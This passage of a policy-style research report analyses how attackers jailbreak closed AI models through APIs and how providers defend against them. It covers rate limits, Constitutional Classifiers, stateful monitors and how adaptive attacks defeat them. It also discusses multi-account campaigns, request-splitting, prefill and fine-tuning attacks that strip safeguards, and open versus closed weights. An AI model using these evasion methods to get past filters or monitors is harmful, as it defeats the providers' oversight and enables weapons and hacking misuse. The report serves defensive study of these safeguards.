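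Prices for top models are also falling. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1 did, and OpenAI's *Compare models* lists the company's newest top model at the same $8 and $40. OpenAI and Anthropic halve their prices for batch processing, where the customer submits many queries at once and gets the answers later. Batches suit repeated sampling but are much less useful for searches in which each input depends on the previous result.

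Even at GPT-6 Astra's prices, a short search is cheap. Eighty queries with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens each would cost $2.80.

### How fast a search can run

Rate limits cap how much an account can send in a given period. Ignoring spending caps, a search takes at least the largest of these four times:

- Q/R, where R is the number of requests allowed per minute
- Q × t_in/K_in, where K_in is the number of input tokens allowed per minute
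- Q × t_out/K_out, where K_out is the number of output tokens allowed per minute
- S × ℓ, where S is the number of steps that must run one after another and ℓ is the time per step

Running 660,000 queries one after another would take 15 days at 2 seconds per query, or 229 days at a speed plausible for a slow reasoning model, 30 seconds per query. Most long searches can test many candidates in parallel, so the limits on requests and tokens matter more than the time per query.

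Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* give the limits below for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Google publishes spending limits but shows request and token limits only inside a customer's account. The last column assumes 200 input tokens per query and no output, and ignores spending limits.

| Provider and tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Spending limit | Time for 660,000 queries† |
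|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | 4,000 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output | $500 a month | 4.4 hours |
| Anthropic, Build | 10,000 | 1.5 million input, 300,000 output | $1,000 a month | 1.5 hours |
| Anthropic, Scale | 13,000 | 4 million input, 800,000 output | $200,000 a month | 51 minutes |
| OpenAI, Build | 5,000 | 1 million | Varies by customer | 2.2 hours |
| OpenAI, Launch | 10,000 | 4 million | Varies by customer | 1.1 hours |
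| OpenAI, Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | Varies by customer | 44 minutes |
| Google, Tier 1 | Not public | Not public | $10 per 10 minutes, $250 cap | Unknown |
| Google, Tier 2 | Not public | Not public | $200 per 10 minutes, $2,000 cap | Unknown |
| Google, Tier 3 | Not public | Not public | $200 per 10 minutes, cap of $20,000 or more | Unknown |

Google has published a limit of $50 per 10 minutes for Tier 2. Companies can also buy Gemini through Google Cloud, which sets no separate request limit for each tier and gives Tier 3 customers a threshold of 10 million tokens per minute for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

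On a small account, the spending cap can be a much tighter limit than the number of requests. With no output, the search would cost $1,056 on Claude Fable 5.2, more than twice the $500 monthly cap on Anthropic's Start tier. With 500 output tokens per query, the output limit would lengthen the search to 55 hours, but it would cost $14,256, which would take 29 months to spend under the cap. On the Scale tier, the same search would finish in about 7 hours and use about 7% of one month's cap. The $528 search on Gemini 4 Argon would exceed Google's $250 cap on Tier 1 but fit within the cap on Tier 2.

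A paying customer can usually move to a higher tier easily. OpenAI upgrades accounts automatically as their total purchases grow. According to Respan, a software vendor, $500 is enough to reach the limits of 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens per minute. Google requires $100 in payments and a three-day wait for Tier 2, and $1,000 and 30 days for Tier 3. Anthropic considers an account's history and standing, and may start new customers on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse.

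Providers also restrict sudden increases in traffic. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing from 1 million to 40 million tokens per minute takes about two and a half hours, so following this advice delays a long search only slightly.

Rate limits have loosened over the past year or so. In September 2025, shortly before the one-bit search on GPT-5, OpenAI raised that model's entry-level limit from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens per minute (Willison, 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*). At about 210 tokens per query, 800,000 queries would have taken 3.9 days under the old limit and 5.6 hours under the new one. They would take 2.8 hours under GPT-6 Astra's entry-level limit.

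### Which searches the limits slow down

Stricter limits would make the longest searches much slower. The next table shows the delay caused by request limits alone. Anthropic's Start tier allows 1,000 requests per minute on some older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the company's lowest paid tier used to allow 50. The table's daily limit is hypothetical.

| Number of queries | 1,000 a minute | 50 a minute | 1,000 a day, one account | 1,000 a day, 100 accounts |
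|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | No real delay | 2 minutes | No real delay | No real delay |
| 10,000 | 10 minutes | 3.3 hours | 10 days | Under a day |
| 256,000 | 4.3 hours | 3.6 days | 256 days | 2.6 days |
| 660,000 | 11 hours | 9.2 days | 660 days | 6.6 days |
| 800,000 | 13.3 hours | 11.1 days | 800 days | 8 days |

Ordinary rate limits barely slow searches that use comparisons or an attacker model. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 5 to 450 queries across their jailbreaks, prompt injections and image attacks. At 50 queries a minute, 450 queries take 9 minutes, and they fit within a limit of 1,000 a day. To slow these searches much, a provider would need a limit of a few dozen queries a day, and that limit would make the API useless to most businesses.

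Repeated sampling with 10,000 attempts is an intermediate case. It takes minutes or hours at ordinary rate limits, but 10 days if the limit is 1,000 queries a day.

A limit of 1,000 queries a day would make a search with hundreds of thousands of queries impractical for most people with one account. But an attacker with 100 accounts could still finish 660,000 queries in a week, because rate limits apply to organizations or projects, not to the people behind them. The limit would also be extremely restrictive for ordinary customers. Anthropic's Start tier allows 4,000 requests per minute on Claude Fable 5.2, or 5.76 million a day if a customer could sustain that rate.

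The larger risk for that attacker is being noticed. Davies and colleagues expect the many blocked requests from their search would get a standard account banned.

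## Can a provider detect a search and cut it off?

A provider that compares each query with earlier ones can catch most off-the-shelf searches, but attackers who adapt their methods have repeatedly evaded this monitoring. Most current filters instead judge each query alone, and the best of them are hard to bypass by hand.

### Filters that judge one query at a time

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the strongest published filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company began with a list of rules, called a constitution, for what to allow and what to block. The rules might allow an explanation of high-school chemistry but block help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote example requests and answers for each category. The team varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing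 them and applying known jailbreak styles.

Anthropic fine-tuned two language models on this material. One checks the request, and the other scores the answer, updating the score after every token the main model writes, and can stop the answer partway through.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying (the central estimate is 4,720), and nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

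The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. The system that went through 3,000 hours of testing was therefore not the one with the low refusal rate. Davies and colleagues note that in the later public test that produced one universal jailbreak, four participants got answers to all eight target questions within seven days.

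*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer text, or get the model to answer in disguised language that looked harmless when read without the question. Such attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. The gap between the two lower scores suggests that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

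Anthropic's new design uses one classifier that reads the answer together with the request. To save money, a cheap check runs on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to the full classifier. In the newest version, the cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the main model computes while writing its answer. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the full classifier.

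The table compares four versions. A serious jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Serious jailbreaks | Test queries | Running cost, relative to the first | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
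| Small classifier, then full classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then full classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The newest version clearly costs much less to run, but its security gain is less certain. If it were no safer than the first version, testers would find about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were no safer than the third version, that chance would be 48%. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but when they reran the older design, its rate was only 0.073%.

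Testers found four universal jailbreaks in the first version, after 27 hours on average, and one in the second, after 100 hours. They found none in the third, but experts outside the bounty program broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. In 1,736 hours of testing, no universal jailbreak was found in the newest version.

Davies and colleagues used their one-bit search to attack the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 as of November 27, 2025. Anthropic began its trial of the newest version on that model four days later, so the results probably don't show how that version would hold up.

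### Why a fixed filter helps a search

A filter that checks each query separately treats an input the same way whether the sender is new or has just sent 10,000 similar ones. An attacker can therefore test a small change, keep it if it helps, and try another. If the filter blocks a query, the attacker loses only the fee, and what they learned from the query remains valid for the rest of the search.

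Even an attacker who learns nothing from the verdicts will probably get through eventually, as with repeated sampling. If the filter wrongly passes one in 10,000 of the attacker's variations, the chance that at least one of 10,000 gets through is 63%. The one-bit search can do much better because it builds on partial successes.

Now suppose that each query also has a chance q of triggering a ban. The chance that the attacker gets through before the ban is about

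p / (p + q)

With q at one in 100, this is only 1%. A detector that misses 99 queries out of 100 would still stop this attacker almost every time, if they can't open another account. With 100 accounts, their chance of success is back up to 63%. An attacker who learns from the verdicts would do better, because they can carry their progress from one account to the next.

The provider needs stateful monitoring to recognize a search, which means judging each query together with earlier ones. An ordinary filter computes a verdict C(x_t) from the current query x_t alone, while a stateful filter computes C(x_t, S_{t−1}), where S_{t−1} is a record of what came before, and then updates the record.

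### Stateful monitoring of image classifiers

Researchers first developed stateful monitoring for image classifiers, where searches are easy to recognize. Many of an attacker's queries are slight variations on one image, and honest users rarely send hundreds of near-copies.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes a system in which the provider stores each account's recent queries. A neural network turns each image into 256 numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. For each new query, the system finds the 50 closest earlier ones and averages their distances. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of a stream of ordinary images, and estimated that storage would cost at most 14 cents per user per month.

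The paper measures how many accounts an attacker would use up, at one per detection. With access only to labels, NES took 325,200 queries per image and set off 6,377 detections. An attack that follows the classifier's decision boundary took 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both averaged one detection every 51 queries, which is about the fastest rate possible because the system needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The most effective disguise tested still set off 97 detections per image.

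This protection is weak if accounts are cheap. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers have many accounts, so it compares each query with earlier queries from all users. It reduces each image to a set of short codes that mostly stay the same when the image changes slightly, which makes matching fast even with millions of stored queries. It rejects matching queries instead of banning accounts. Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries and cut their success rate to 0%, even when attackers kept sending queries after rejections.

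These results didn't hold up against attacks designed to evade monitoring. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four systems, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues. For each system, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. The extra queries cost at most about $18 per image and often less than $1. Making Blacklight stricter raised its false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

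The 2019 and 2023 results together also suggest that hiding scores makes monitoring more effective. With access to scores, NES needed 861 queries and 18 accounts to beat Chen and colleagues' system, compared with 6,377 accounts with labels alone. The two teams attacked different classifiers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A search that gets less information from each query has to send more queries, which gives the monitor more chances to detect it.

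Stricter monitoring catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users, and better engineering can't fully remove this trade-off. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rates of a general class of these monitoring systems.

### Why text is harder to monitor

An image attack has to stay close to the original picture, but a jailbreak can use any wording that gets the answer. Two queries from the same search may share few words, so the monitor has to compare their meanings. An embedding model allows an approximate comparison by turning each text into a list of numbers that reflects its content.

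Honest users also send similar queries. A business might send the same instructions thousands of times a day with a different customer email each time, and a class of students might ask about the same homework. Similarity alone is weak evidence of an attack, so the monitor also has to judge whether a group of similar queries is harmful. In recent systems, another language model does this.

Attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, so the monitor may have to compare each query with traffic from every customer, quickly enough to act before the model answers.

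Attacks are also rare, so even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is part of an attack, and that a monitor flags 90% of those conversations and 1% of all others. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 that are part of an attack and about 10,000 that aren't. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, so the provider couldn't simply ban everyone the monitor flagged.

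### Tests on language models

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested monitoring that follows one user at a time. The attacker splits a harmful question into harmless-looking parts, asks a strong model each part, and has a weaker model combine the answers. This defeats filters that judge each query alone, as a search can, though it isn't an optimization. When asked 50 difficult biology questions directly, GPT-5 usually refused and gave the right answer about 1% of the time. Splitting the questions raised this to 51%.

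The study measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. Llama-3-70B scored 0.71 when it judged prompts separately and 0.86 when it read up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts together. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on these attacks improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

Every detector tested produced many more false alarms when harmful prompts were a small share of a user's traffic. The test also assumed that the provider could trace all of an attacker's queries to one user.

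Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped that assumption and built a monitor that works across accounts:

1. An ordinary filter gives each request a suspicion score.
2. An embedding model turns the request into a list of numbers. The monitor adds it to the most similar cluster of earlier requests, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
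3. Each cluster keeps a record of its most suspicious requests.
4. When the evidence in a cluster passes a threshold, a language model reads the suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

The monitor compares a new request with the center of each cluster, which is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. It added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

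The team tested the monitor on hacking tasks that an AI system had split among several accounts, hidden in simulated traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary filter caught 55% at the same rate of false refusals. With 10 harmless conversations per harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% and the filter caught 75%, at similar rates of false refusals.

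These improvements are useful but modest, and the false refusals would be a serious problem in practice. The false refusal rate of 1.47% is about 30 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's newest classifiers, though the two rates were measured on different kinds of traffic.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, using 1,159 user IDs. To the team's surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt across accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. But the team don't claim to have solved the problem, since a careful attacker can still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

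*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani et al., November 2026) tested a similar monitor against automated jailbreak searches. The one-bit search made up to 250,000 queries per harmful request, and PAIR, which uses an attacker model, made up to 9,600. Both received only the defense's decision to allow or block each query. Once a cluster contained five queries, a language model read a sample of them. If it judged the group harmful, the monitor blocked every later query in that cluster.

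| Attack | Success against an ordinary filter | Success with the monitor added |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit search | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% |

The monitor stopped these searches by cutting off their feedback. Once it blocked a cluster, it blocked every new query in that cluster, so the responses no longer showed which inputs were better. It also stopped repeated sampling. However, when the researchers adapted their attacks to the monitor, success rates rose again, to as high as 100%.

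The monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless queries when no attack was under way, compared with 0.35% for the ordinary filter. Sabolić and colleagues think that better instructions for the language model might lower this rate, but they haven't tested that.

Some features of the experiment favored the attacker. The defense relied on general-purpose models instead of classifiers trained for the job. It also had no account data, so it couldn't ban anyone or detect that thousands of blocked queries came from the same customer. And an attack counted as successful if the defense let the request through, whether or not a model would have given a harmful answer.

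Short searches are harder to catch than any of these. The comparison search on GPT-4.1 mini needed an average of 4.9 queries, so it would often finish before a cluster of five formed. A provider also can't monitor the part of a search that runs on the attacker's own surrogate model.

### What account data adds

Besides the text of a query, a real provider knows which account sent it, when that account opened, how the customer pays and which internet addresses they use. It can also count each customer's blocked queries, and hundreds of blocked requests about biological weapons from one account would be hard to explain innocently.

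Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring queries in batches. Their own accounts were exempt from bans, so their results don't show how far the search would have got with ordinary accounts. As a rough illustration, suppose a provider closes any account after 100 blocked queries. If the classifier blocked only a tenth of the 660,000 queries in the search on Claude, the attacker would lose 660 accounts.

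How much a ban slows an attacker depends on how hard it is to open another account. A new email address takes almost no effort to create. A payment card, phone number or government ID is harder to replace, and the provider can use it to recognize the same person if they come back.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced ID checks for organizations that wanted to use some of its more advanced models through the API. One ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Under a rule like that, an attacker who needed 660 accounts in a month would need 660 IDs. The attacker could still use stolen or borrowed IDs, and some honest customers can't or won't provide one.

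A provider can also restrict help on a sensitive subject for most customers and open it to people it has vetted through identity checks. OpenAI launched a trusted-access program of this kind for cybersecurity work in February 2026. Such programs make strict filters more practical, because the specialists most affected by false alarms can apply for an exemption, but they also make vetted accounts more valuable to steal.

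### Campaigns that use thousands of accounts

Well-funded attackers can get thousands of accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. One proxy network, which relayed requests for others, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the data-collection traffic with unrelated customer requests.

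The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would be unremarkable for a business. Anthropic linked them through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. The same month, OpenAI told US lawmakers that people connected with DeepSeek had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from.

The 24,000 accounts are nearly four times the number NES would have needed to fool one image classifier in the 2019 study. A defense that relies on using up an attacker's accounts may therefore stop an individual but not a large company or a government. Anthropic detected these campaigns, but banning the accounts doesn't take back the answers a company has already collected.

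Brown and colleagues describe an espionage campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against thirty targets and split the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

### Bug bounties and rapid patching

Providers can also pay outsiders to find weaknesses before attackers do. Testers found 21 serious jailbreaks across the four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. The provider then has to fix each weakness faster than attackers can find new ones.

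Suppose that attackers need T days to find a jailbreak, the provider blocks it L days later, and the attackers immediately start looking for another. They then have a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

L / (T + L)

If the fix takes two days, the share is 67% when the search takes one day and 17% when it takes ten. Monitoring can lower the share by slowing the search and by revealing a working jailbreak sooner.

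We have little direct evidence of how long individual fixes hold. The bounty results suggest that Anthropic's redesigns made successful jailbreaks rarer but not much slower to find. Serious jailbreaks of the third version took 33 hours on average to find, and the only one in the newest version took 30. Someone with the right idea could still succeed in about a week of full-time work, though most of the 1,736 hours testers spent on the newest version produced no serious jailbreak.

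Published monitoring systems have a mixed record. Blacklight appeared in June 2020, and Feng and colleagues released their attacks on it in March 2023. The cluster monitor for language models appeared in May 2026, and the adapted attacks followed six months later. These intervals depend partly on when researchers chose to look for attacks. Published systems are also easier to study than a commercial monitor, which the provider can change without notice.

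## How much safety does keeping the weights behind an API add?

Keeping a model's weights behind an API lets the provider filter every exchange, fix a weakness for all users at once and close an attacker's account after release. These controls probably add more safety than hiding the gradients does, since searches without gradients often find jailbreaks anyway. But they help only if the provider uses them, and some providers hardly do.

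### What changes when someone has the weights

| | With only an API | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Temporary; every query needs the jailbreak | Permanent, by changing the model |
| Searching for jailbreaks | The provider can record every query | Nobody else sees the search |
| Outside filters | The provider can check every exchange | The user can leave them out |
| Patches | Reach all users at once | Don't reach copies already downloaded |
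| Access | The provider can withdraw it | Nobody can withdraw it |
| Capability after safeguards fail | Depends on the jailbreak | Usually close to full |

Removing refusals takes little data. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a software package for testing what open models can do without their safeguards, includes a training set of 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The toolkit also tunes the training settings automatically, because earlier researchers found that small changes in settings could defeat even safeguards designed to resist tampering. Another method, abliteration, edits the weights directly to suppress refusals. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary in CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, treats abliterated open models as a distinct terrorism risk. Once someone shares an abliterated model, other people can use it without doing any training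 themselves.

Running a large model is harder. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes a Chinese model with 3 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, holding it in memory would take 38 graphics processors with 80 GB each. A company or a well-funded group could rent that many, but most individuals would have to use a smaller model or someone else's server.

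An API also lets the provider fix a jailbreak for everyone, although the provider still has to do it. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, through DeepSeek's own API. The model refused every direct harmful request. Three simple attacks then succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every subject tested, including biological and chemical weapons. One was a public jailbreak for the previous version, which worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes of effort. DeepSeek can't fix the copies people have downloaded, but it could have blocked a known jailbreak on its own servers.

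An API provider can restrict individual users, which a developer can't do to someone running a downloaded model. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back a suspicious user's answer while it runs further checks, or block that user from a model. A business that builds on the API can label its users with identifiers, so OpenAI can cut off one person without cutting off the whole business.

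### Does jailbreaking make a model less capable?

Providers have had some reason to hope that jailbreaking makes a model less capable. Many jailbreaks ask the model to read a cipher or play an elaborate role, which can distract it from the question. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues named this loss of capability the jailbreak tax. On Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found it ranged from almost nothing for fine-tuning to more than 90% for PAIR.

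The tax is much smaller on stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards, and 19 of them used ciphers. The team, who work at Anthropic, put harmless multiple-choice science questions from five benchmarks through each jailbreak, as a stand-in for harmful ones. They measured the relative loss

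(a − a_J) / a

where a is the model's normal accuracy and a_J its accuracy under the jailbreak. A model that drops from 80% to 60% has lost 25%.

Across the jailbreaks and benchmarks, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at maximum effort. On every benchmark, jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. Stronger models lose less partly because they can read ciphers that weaker ones cannot. Role-play and injected instructions reduce performance very little in models above Haiku.

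Jailbreaks lowered performance more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a test of biology knowledge. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to lower performance more.

An attacker also has to get past the provider's classifier. Zhu and colleagues tested this separately, using 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers.

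| Jailbreak | Requests that got past the classifier | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit search (Boundary Point Jailbreaking) | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Best hand-written prompt | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most of the others | Near zero | Varied widely |

Davies and colleagues' one-bit search therefore did best on both measures. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the string it finds affects the classifier without changing the question, so the model can ignore the string and answer normally. Making the string better at fooling the classifier didn't reduce the model's capability any further.

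The test used the latest classifier that Anthropic had deployed, so the attack isn't limited to the version that Davies and colleagues beat in 2025. But Anthropic's own staff ran the search, and the result doesn't show whether account monitoring would have caught an outsider.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more in practice. For each jailbreak and benchmark, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, which a real attacker without an answer key couldn't do. In a preliminary experiment with a longer agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. The questions were also harmless, and all the models came from one company.

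Even so, a provider can't count on the tax to protect a strong model from a skilled attacker. Zhu and colleagues advise developers to leave it out of their safety cases, which are their arguments that a model is safe to release. The DeepSeek test supports this advice for a different model family, since the jailbroken V4-Pro kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding. An API attacker with the best jailbreak can therefore use almost as much of the model's ability as someone with the weights.

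### Fine-tuning services as an exception

Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI, 2024) concluded in a policy brief that closed models with a fine-tuning service are much closer to open models in risk. It drew on a 2023 experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train away the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to the brief, this took 10 training examples and cost less than $0.20.

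Providers have since added checks. Microsoft screens the training data on its Azure service, rejects jobs with too much harmful content, and tests the trained model before the customer can use it. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks any model that fails too often in any category. OpenAI tells the customer which categories the model failed, and Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that its screening stops. Both practices are fair to honest customers, but they also let attackers learn from rejected attempts at little cost.

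In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic until they gave detailed answers to nearly any harmful request. OpenAI's service and the one that hosted Claude 3 Haiku screened for harmful training but didn't stop the researchers, and Google's Vertex AI did no such screening. The average job cost $50 and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Of the four OpenAI models tested on general knowledge, three scored about as well as before fine-tuning, and GPT-4.1 mini scored worse.

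Still, these attackers had less freedom than someone with the weights, because every answer from a fine-tuned model passes through the provider's servers. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same project, notes that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped the attacks on closed models. More careful attacks can get past a filter, however. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one on GPT-4 that defeated four layers of defense, including data screening and classifiers on the answers.

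Harmful training jobs are also hard to detect in advance, because each training example can look innocent. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested an AI agent as a detector on eight kinds of attack that ordinary content filters missed. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after training, and run tests on it. With all these tools, it caught 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

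That false-alarm rate comes from 100 audits of five harmless models, so it reflects a single mistake. Even if it's accurate, most alarms would be false when attacks are rare, as with query monitoring. If one job in 1,000 were harmful, only about 5% of alarms would be correct. Reviewing every alarm by hand may still be practical, because customers submit far fewer training jobs than queries.

The exception is getting smaller because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, and its supervised fine-tuning covers only the GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI's notice doesn't give a reason, so the closure may have nothing to do with safety. Fine-tuned models also stop working when their base model is shut down. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027, which will disable every customer's fine-tuned versions of them, whereas nobody could disable every copy of an open model.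 Closing a fine-tuning service also removes a source of leaked scores, such as the training losses that Labunets and colleagues used against Gemini.

### Which route would a determined attacker take?

An attacker can pick whichever model is easiest to break, as long as it is good enough for the task. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, the research nonprofit behind the DeepSeek test, estimates how much the difficulty varies. FAR.AI built a tool that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It then estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

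On Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every subject cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. An attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tool would cost more than $14,000. All four models have private weights, so the more than hundredfold difference in cost comes from how well their developers protect them.

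The one-bit search on an older Claude model cost far less than $14,000 in fees once its developers had it working. FAR.AI also assumed a low-effort attacker, and found that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten for some models.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to search. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*) tested the 3-trillion-weight Moonshot model that Franzen describes. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4% of requests.

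Prefill lets an attacker write the compliant opening that GCG has to search for. A provider can remove the feature, as Anthropic has done, but someone running the weights can always write the start of the answer because they control the software that generates it. This is one of the clearest cases where a well-run API adds safety.

Records of real attacks suggest that attackers often don't need even this much technique. In August 2026, the security research group Cisco Talos published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompts and other files that attackers had accidentally exposed while using AI tools. The attackers usually just claimed to own the target system or to be taking part in an authorized test, and the model complied. Some also split an operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The analysis reports no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

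Refusals did sometimes hold. One model refused to keep helping a man who controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs, but it had already built him a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic. Another attacker failed to persuade a model to look for weaknesses in apps on Telegram, a messaging service, so he switched to an uncensored model. With its help, he took a database containing records of more than 1,300 users.

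According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), these attackers mostly used closed models. The models' providers could have seen the prompts and blocked the accounts, which again suggests that safety depends more on whether providers use their control over access than on whether they have it.

The records underrepresent careful attackers, who leave fewer files behind. They also involve hacking and fraud, where honest security work can look much like a crime. Filters for biological weapons content are stricter, and a false claim of permission is unlikely to get past the best ones.

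Most attackers have quicker options than query-only optimization, so it isn't the main threat from them. They can ask plainly, invent an excuse, copy a public jailbreak or switch to a weaker model, each of which takes minutes or hours. A long search makes sense when those fail, mostly when the attacker needs the strongest closed models for a closely guarded subject. Even then, they might prefer to train an open model on a guarded model's harmless answers. Optimization matters most for a small group of skilled and patient attackers, but they may be the ones who could do the most harm.

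### The case for structured access

The main argument for keeping weights private comes from Toby Shevlane, who called the approach structured access in a 2022 paper. The developer lets people use the model through an interface that limits what they can do with it and prevents them from modifying or copying it. The developer can also start with strict limits and relax them as it learns more, whereas releasing the weights can't be undone.

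In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published draft guidance on the misuse of AI models. It treats limits on access as one kind of safeguard and warns that developers have few options once the weights are widely available. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives similar examples of safeguards for the most capable models. A developer might open its API only to vetted users at first, expand access as monitoring results come in, or initially withhold the weights.

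Companies already vary access by customer, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity work. OpenAI will retire its GPT-5.5 cyber preview in February 2027 and advises customers to move to "the most capable cyber model available to you", which depends on each customer's permissions.

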